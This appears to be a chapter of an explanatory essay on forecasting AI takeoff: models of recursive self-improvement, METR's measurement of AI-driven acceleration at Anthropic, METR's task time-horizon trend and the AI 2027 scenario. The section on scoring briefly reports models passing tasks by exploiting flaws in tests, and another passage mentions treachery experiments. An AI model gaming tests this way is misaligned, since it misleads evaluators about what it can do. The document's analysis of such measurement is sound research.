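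In a 1965 paper, the British statistician I. J. Good described a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind.

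Good's argument supports the claim that such a machine could design a better one, but it doesn't show how long that would take. Suppose each new machine does research twice as fast as the last, but the next improvement takes three times as much research. Each generation then takes one and a half times as long as the last, so progress slows even though every machine is better than its designer. An explosion requires the machines' research speed to grow faster than the amount of research each improvement takes, and he had no measurements of either.

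### Davidson's simulation

Davidson tried to quantify the loop in a 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" here means the period in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

The model starts from a training requirement, as Cotra's anchors do. Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do every job would take 10^36 FLOP to train with the algorithms of 2020, and that a ten-thousandth of this would be enough for 20% of jobs. The simulation then repeats four steps:

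1. Developers spend money on chips, and on research into better chips and algorithms.
2. The chips and the research increase the effective compute of the largest training run.
3. The larger run produces an AI that can do more tasks, including research tasks.
4. The AI's work adds to that of human researchers, and its economic value attracts more investment, which pays for the next round.

In Cotra's model, chips and algorithms improve at rates she set in advance, while in Davidson's they improve faster as AI does more of the research.

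Tasks that AI can't yet do limit how much it can speed up a project. If AI does half of a project instantly and people do the other half at their usual speed, the project takes half as long. Automating 90% of the work in this way would make the project ten times as fast. Davidson's model gives a somewhat larger speedup, because people whose tasks AI has taken over can move to the tasks that remain.

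Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives the main result as about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do 100%, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Deployment could take longer.

The blog compares such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still deadly. It also points out that a gradual takeoff can bring powerful AI sooner than a sudden one, because in Davidson's model mediocre AI speeds up research for years beforehand. If powerful AI depended on a single insight, AI would contribute little to research until someone had that insight.

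The three-year figure depends on how much progress additional research buys. A much simpler model shows why.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured so that doubling A halves the computation needed for a given result. Let R be the amount of research effort. Then

A'/A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of A, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but economists usually expect a smaller speedup because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of constant size makes progress half as fast once A has doubled.

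Now suppose that AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R, and absorbing the proportion into c, gives

A'/A = c × A^(λ−β)

This is the core of Roodman's equation for world output, with λ − β in place of his B. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table gives examples in which the first doubling takes a year.

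| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.4 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 6.4 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.23 | 6.5 years |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take just under six years in the first row and about 30 years in the last. The first two rows have the same r, the ratio of λ to β, which determines whether growth accelerates. Progress speeds up more slowly in the second row because how sharply growth accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

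A λ of 1.2 means that doubling the effort more than doubles the rate of progress, which may look odd. One possible explanation is that better software could make each AI researcher cleverer as well as cheaper to run. The equation includes only the quantity of effort, so any gain in quality appears as a higher λ.

As with Roodman's curve, r above 1 implies infinite output at a finite date, which can't literally happen. Any given ability must require some minimum amount of computation. As software approached that limit, improvements would become harder to find, β would rise, and r would eventually fall below 1. An explosion could still be very large before that happened.

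### Estimating r from past research

It is hard to estimate λ and β separately, but a steady trend reveals their ratio. If research effort and quality have both grown at constant rates, the benefit of extra researchers must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of the work. In that case

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues collected figures of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, or about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 5. Their estimates for the American economy as a whole imply an r of about 0.3.

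Estimates for software also fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually complete records of the changes they test. For AI in general, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Tom Houlden for the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. That range includes values at which progress would fizzle out as well as values at which it would explode.

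Much of the uncertainty about r for AI comes from what counts as research effort. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency tripled each year. By a rough calculation, r is about 1.6 if research effort doubled every year over the same period, and about 0.8 if it quadrupled. The computing power that companies use for experiments may have grown much faster than their research staff, so including it could push r below 1.

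### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. An AI that replaces human researchers adds labour but doesn't directly add computing power. If research effort is the geometric mean of the two, doubling only the labour raises it by about 41%. The effective λ is then half as large, so an r of 1.2 falls to 0.6 and the explosion doesn't happen. If testing each idea takes a fixed amount of computing power and researchers already have more ideas than they can test, extra labour doesn't speed up research.

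People who still expect an explosion reply that more labour can make experiments more productive. Researchers with unlimited assistants could catch bugs before a training run, stop hopeless runs early, and test more ideas on small models. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments of a given size. But a trick that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, much of the efficiency gain goes into making each experiment bigger, and the number of experiments barely rises.

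In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek to estimate whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. In their basic model, it could do so easily. In a second version, which accounted for the growing size of the largest models, the two were complements, and extra labour was of little use without extra chips. The results differ because the two versions count experiments in different ways, both of them reasonable. Data from four companies can't show which way is right, particularly because labour and computing power mostly grew together.

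### How strong the loop was in September 2026

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which covers the whole research feedback loop, or "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). The paper represents AI progress as a network of causes and effects. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the effect when the cause rises by 1%. The paper shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

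For example, suppose people still do most of the important research, so that making AI 1% better raises total research effort by only 0.3%. If r is 1.2, the strength of the loop is 0.3 × 1.2, or 0.36. An initial improvement of 1% then leads to a further 0.36%, then another 0.13%, and so on, with the total levelling off at about 1.56%. If the strength were above 1, each round would be bigger than the last.

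Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that current feedback loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think the loops are getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI could get better at raising scores on AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work, and explosive growth in that narrow ability might then hardly affect the economy.

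Another analysis from September, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), derives a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, with a threshold at 1. Above 1, the improvement in each development cycle leads to a larger improvement in the next. The self-improvement loop can pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, much as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. Progress can also be rapid for other reasons while the number is below 1, so a measured speed-up doesn't establish that the loop has passed the threshold.

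### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company also reported that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026) reports that by August Claude did about a quarter of the research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI has set a target of building an AI researcher by March 2028 rather than providing a measurement, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the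 company as "making strong progress".

None of these numbers can go directly into the equation. An AI that writes most of the code might add little to research effort if programmers had spent most of their time deciding what to write. Similarly, an AI that does a quarter of the research work might be doing the easiest quarter.

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees for its February 2026 risk report, according to METR. In a review that May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions. People can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

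The tools have improved since then, but the evidence from self-reports hasn't improved much. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR found that the typical respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, but it cautioned that the true effect may be smaller. Another randomised trial would be more convincing, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* says its trial method has become unreliable. People who depend on AI every day may not agree to work without it, so such a trial can lose the participants who benefit most.

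### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied AI's effect on research more closely than any of these surveys could. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and algorithmic efficiency, and spending on AI agents over time. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

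Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main conclusions of a report METR published on 5 November. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who sees only the released models could still argue that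 progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace if it did not use AI, and with AI it is progressing at twice its old pace. AI would then be making its research about 1.7 times as fast.

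This estimate surprised people who follow the subject closely, including some at METR. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, gives METR's reason for having doubted that a marked acceleration was likely. Improvements get harder to find and depend on growing computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and he now says he was seriously wrong.

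### Doubts about the factor of two

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez calls this a fair point about the scores, but adds that METR did not rely mainly on them. The evidence METR found most informative is in the parts of the report that Anthropic redacted.

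METR also repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and sets of tests, and with certain models left out. Nearly every version gave a factor of about two. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one arbitrary choice, but all the versions share some weaknesses. Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make a normal pace afterwards look like an acceleration. Its speed-up is also smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past, so part of the speed-up may have been catching up.

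The index also mainly covers tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (2026), report METR's caution that progress may not have sped up as much on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. The index could also understate the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR points out that AI's mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even as AI has helped solve famous open problems.

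The staff polls support METR's estimate less than they seem to. Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR regards these reports as very weak evidence. A 12-fold gain is compatible with a company that is only twice as fast. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. But the polls are also compatible with a much smaller or larger effect.

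### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of what might hold progress back. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to state whether they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence.

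Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded on the day of publication in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his view, details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers unable to judge the 80% figure for themselves.

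The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Its August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private data. The claim was therefore literally true, but an estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't establish that the acceleration is below 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026) reports that METR, in a separate review, found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic stated in a later filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold.

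### The same speed-up with two different futures

METR's measurement is evidence about the current rate of progress, the left side of the equation, but it doesn't show whether r is above 1. With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, a company could double its pace by raising its research effort 2.7-fold, and AI assistance could provide much of that increase.

The two cases only separate later. If software efficiency triples each year, two years of progress is a ninefold gain. Suppose that Anthropic has just achieved a ninefold gain in 12 months, that AI now does all the research, and that progress follows the equation with β at 1. If λ is 1.2, the next ninefold gain takes about eight months and the one after that about five. If λ is 0.7, the next takes about 23 months and the one after that nearly four years. Rodriguez describes a future in which the time for two years of progress shrinks from a year to six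 months, then three months, then six weeks. For the time to halve at each step like this, λ would have to be about 1.3.

METR found no sign that computing power, data or a shortage of algorithmic ideas would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. This is some evidence against a low r, but METR's view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the result. The finding also doesn't settle the dispute about experiments, because Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout. Nobody observed what happens when AI labour multiplies while the number of chips stays fixed.

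Better measurements of λ and β would not test the form of the equation. The equation treats the quality of software as a single number, although AI may improve quickly at coding and slowly at choosing research questions. It also assumes that the exponents stay the same while A grows a thousandfold, and that research effort keeps pace with A. METR, however, was told that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people. Employees described "signs of life" in fully autonomous research, but AI by itself could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

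Applying the equation to METR's index also requires assuming that each point represents the same percentage gain in efficiency, since the index isn't defined that way. If later points represent smaller gains, a doubling in points gained per year overstates the acceleration in A.

A hindcast could test some of this. Researchers would fit the equation to Anthropic's records up to, say, October 2025, enter the actual growth in AI labour and computing power since then, and check whether the equation predicts the speed-up. They would also need to repeat the test at other companies, just as Farmer and Lafond repeated theirs across 53 technologies. The records METR saw of algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents are a natural starting point, but the public version of the report doesn't include the data.

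## METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can do

Outsiders can check METR's best-known trend more easily than its study of Anthropic, because METR publishes the underlying results. Its researchers time skilled people on computer tasks, test which ones each AI model can do, and compare the length of those tasks with the model's release date. The length of the tasks AI can do has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Forecasters extend the trend to estimate when AI will be able to do tasks that take a programmer a month.

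### The measurement, step by step

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is a multiple-choice question about which file is a shell script, and it takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The measurement has five steps:

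1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length. If METR has no usable times for a task, someone estimates its length.
2. The AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. The researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate at different task lengths.
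4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.
5. They plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. On this scale, a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

The curve in the third step has a simple form:

odds of success = (h/t)^β

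Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 1. On a 12-hour task the odds of success are even. A three-hour task is a quarter as long, so the odds are 4 to 1, an 80% chance, and the 80% horizon is three hours. With a β of 0.6 the curve is flatter, and the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, not to how long the model works. AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

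GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are too easy, every horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. A tenfold error in all the horizons would move a forecast by only about two years.

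METR extended the trend line to tasks of 167 hours, the working hours in a month, and got a central date of mid-2029. The 80% interval was about two years wide, but it didn't account for future changes in the trend. Fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 gave a date around 2027.

### Two revisions in early 2026

In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. It added Claude Opus 4.6 in February. These are some of the results:

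| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

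The new tasks changed the trend as well as the estimates for individual models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new set better, but the models had not changed, so the measured speed of progress partly depends on which tasks METR includes.

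In March, METR (2026) explained that it had just corrected an error in its curve fitting. The fit had penalised large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling, so the correction hardly affects long-range forecasts.

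### One trend, three dates

A 167-hour month is 13.9 times as long as Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings. How long these take depends on which models go into the fit:

| First models in the fit | Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 167 hours | 80% horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | September 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | July 2028 |
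| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | October 2027 |

The last column starts from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR gave that figure for the best public models of early 2026. The column also assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, as Kwa and colleagues found.

The dates for 50% success differ by 13 months, even though the starting point and the method are the same. Error ranges don't remove this problem. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, fits the trend from both 2019 and 2023 and resamples the models 10,000 times for each fit. The ranges reflect which models are included, but they can't show which starting year is right.

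A forecaster has to choose the window on other grounds, such as an explanation of why growth changed. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* says growth sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold because developers began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The post expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and can no longer expand so quickly. This explanation is a deductive premise about how developers train models. A forecaster who accepts it shouldn't extend the 89-day trend for long, but the horizons alone don't show whether it is true.

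### How the 2025 forecast has done

Nobody can check the forecast for month-long tasks yet, but the trend also implies horizons for models released since the forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. At 207 days per doubling, the leading model should have reached 2.5 hours when Opus 4.5 came out that November and 3.2 hours when Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR measured 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and both predictions are below the 95% intervals for those measurements.

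Kwa and colleagues had also reported a shorter doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024. Extrapolating at that rate gives 3.8 hours for November and just over five hours for February. Both are inside the intervals, though the second only barely.

The slower trend did a little better than this comparison suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon may have been longer than an hour, and not every later model was so far ahead. On the old tasks, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also from November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes and called the result "on-trend". Still, Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote in a January post for METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. With a seven-month doubling time, they would have grown only 2.4-fold.

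The extrapolation correctly predicted rapid growth, but the long-run version was too low by a factor of about four after one year. This comparison tests the forecast against later events, though one year and a handful of models are too little evidence to judge its accuracy over five years.

### Does the curve bend upwards?

If growth was faster than the 2025 trend, the doubling time may be shrinking. The best theoretical argument for this is that an AI able to do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. Kwa calls this a good argument. AI that speeds up AI research could also shorten the doubling time. The growth rates for 2019, 2023 and 2024 are progressively faster.

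However, the argument doesn't establish when the bend begins, and horizons could grow exponentially for another ten years first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, reports that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve like the one Roodman fitted to world output.

Measurement error may also explain part of the later acceleration. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, recent models look better than they are. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the acceleration in early 2026 was real.

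The shape of the curve matters much more for distant forecasts than for near ones. Suppose the next doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would grow to a month in about 430 days, compared with 500 if the doubling time stayed constant. But the horizon would become infinite after 1,310 days, in September 2029, when constant doubling would have brought it to about six working years. Kwa notes that the AI Futures Project's date for AI taking over coding at a leading company can move between 2028 and 2050 depending on this assumption, and that there is little data to settle it.

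### Running out of long tasks

METR can only measure a model's horizon well if some of the tasks are too hard for the model. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe Mythos as the last point on the chart. The method had been public for 14 months by then. Reaching the limit this soon is not unusual, since Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release.

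Small choices can change the estimate a lot near this limit. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on five public exercises in machine-learning research. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them.

In another check, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This lowered its horizon from 12 hours to nine, even though it raised the model's success rate. The few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve fairly flat, and there were too few long tasks to pull it down at longer task lengths. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply.

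These problems change the forecast date less than the choice of window does. The drop from 12 hours to about seven is three-quarters of a doubling, or about three months at the 131-day rate. More seriously, METR can't check the forecast with its present tasks. If the 89-day trend holds, a model will reach a horizon of one month around January 2027, but METR could only tell from those tasks that the model's horizon is above 16 hours.

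Even if METR writes longer tasks, AI models may not find them harder in proportion to their length. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also rises little beyond 30 hours, models could go from day-long to month-long tasks very quickly, but if it rises steeply, they could take much longer than the trend predicts.

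Their analysis also partly supports METR's chart. They calculated a separate ability score for each model from all its results, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. The chart may therefore be a good record of how fast AI has improved at these tasks, even where its figures in minutes and hours are misleading.

### What counts as a success

A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. METR normally counts this as a failure. In June, METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways:

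| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, which is about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. There is no obviously correct way to score attempts in which a model cheated. Such an attempt is not evidence that the model can do the task, but the model might have succeeded without cheating, so counting every such attempt as a failure could underestimate the model's ability.

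A 50% success rate is also a low standard. On the older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% threshold leaves out reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI.

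On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that each attempt has a 50% chance of success. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them, but this is often hard to know in advance.

This variation may also explain why the 80% horizon is so short. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task got longer by the length of the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The actual fraction is between a tenth and a quarter, probably because some short tasks are very hard for AI while some long ones are easy.

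If both horizons keep growing at the same rate, requiring 80% success only delays the forecast result, by between nine and 19 months in the earlier table. Some work needs success rates of 98% or more, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no scoring errors.

### From test tasks to messy work

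METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while real work often has vague goals and depends on other people. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are too unrealistic to reveal much about AI's effect on jobs, and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers.

Kwa and colleagues had tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or its environment kept changing. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the others. They also tested models on some jobs from METR's own software projects. Contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times. A 12-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take an experienced employee only 40 minutes to about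 two and a half hours.

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the difference is much larger. OpenAI and Google had published figures on how often their own models succeed at real internal research tasks of different lengths. From these, Naam derived 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He estimated that the same models' horizons on METR's scale would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

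Those multiples depend on estimated horizons, because METR had not measured the models. Naam converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% horizons, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. This gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, but the longest 80% horizon he cites from METR is four hours, for Mythos. He accepts that familiarity with the work could explain a tenfold gap. If it explains a gap of five to 18 times, which is METR's range, the unexplained gap is about two to eight times. An eightfold gap is three doublings, which take about a year at one doubling every 131 days.

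Naam's point about growth is a bigger challenge to the forecast. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. If that continues, the horizon for real research tasks follows its own, slower trend, and METR's chart can't be used to predict when AI will automate those tasks, even after a correction for messiness. This would contradict what Kwa and colleagues found on their messier tasks.

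A few months at one company are not enough to establish a slower trend. As models improve, researchers may also give them harder tasks that take people just as long, which would keep the success rate down even if the models were getting much better. Naam's adjustment for impossible tasks doesn't fully remove this effect. His finding is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast, because that estimate covers well-specified tasks.

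In July, METR proposed a different kind of measurement, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement on an open-ended problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between zero and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

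Better models can keep scoring higher on an open-ended problem, so this measure should remain useful for longer than a fixed set of tasks. It also includes the cost of experiments, which time horizons leave out. But six models on one project are too few to establish a trend, and the contest still has a precise goal that a computer can score.

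## AI 2027, a dated scenario graded as it unfolds

METR's trend gives a date for month-long tasks, but it doesn't cover what AI companies would do with a system that can complete them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over a company's programming at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. It gives dates and figures for many events along the way, so readers can compare it with reality as those dates pass. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. He had written a scenario of this kind before, and readers can now check most of it.

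### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT launched, Kokotajlo published a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he wrote down his best guess for the coming year, treated it as if it had happened, and then predicted the year after.

Some of his guesses extended trends, such as the growth in model size that Cotra had studied. Others came from asking what developers would obviously try next. Developers who have a program that predicts text well can train it to hold a conversation, then have it write notes to itself before answering, and then set several copies to check one another's work. These steps later became chatbots, chain-of-thought reasoning and AI agents. The essay also described training runs costing over $100 million, American limits on chip exports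 to China, useful AI assistants in 2026, and safety researchers who set up situations in which an AI could benefit from treachery and then argued about what the results meant.

Kokotajlo expected companies to build chip factories much faster than they did. He thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used coding, mathematics and web research. His worst misses were political. In the essay, AI propaganda and censorship become so common that liberals and conservatives end up on separate versions of the internet. He now thinks he was probably wrong about this, but he adds that the propaganda could be widespread without outsiders noticing, which makes the prediction hard to score even after its date has passed.

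*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for the first three years:

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

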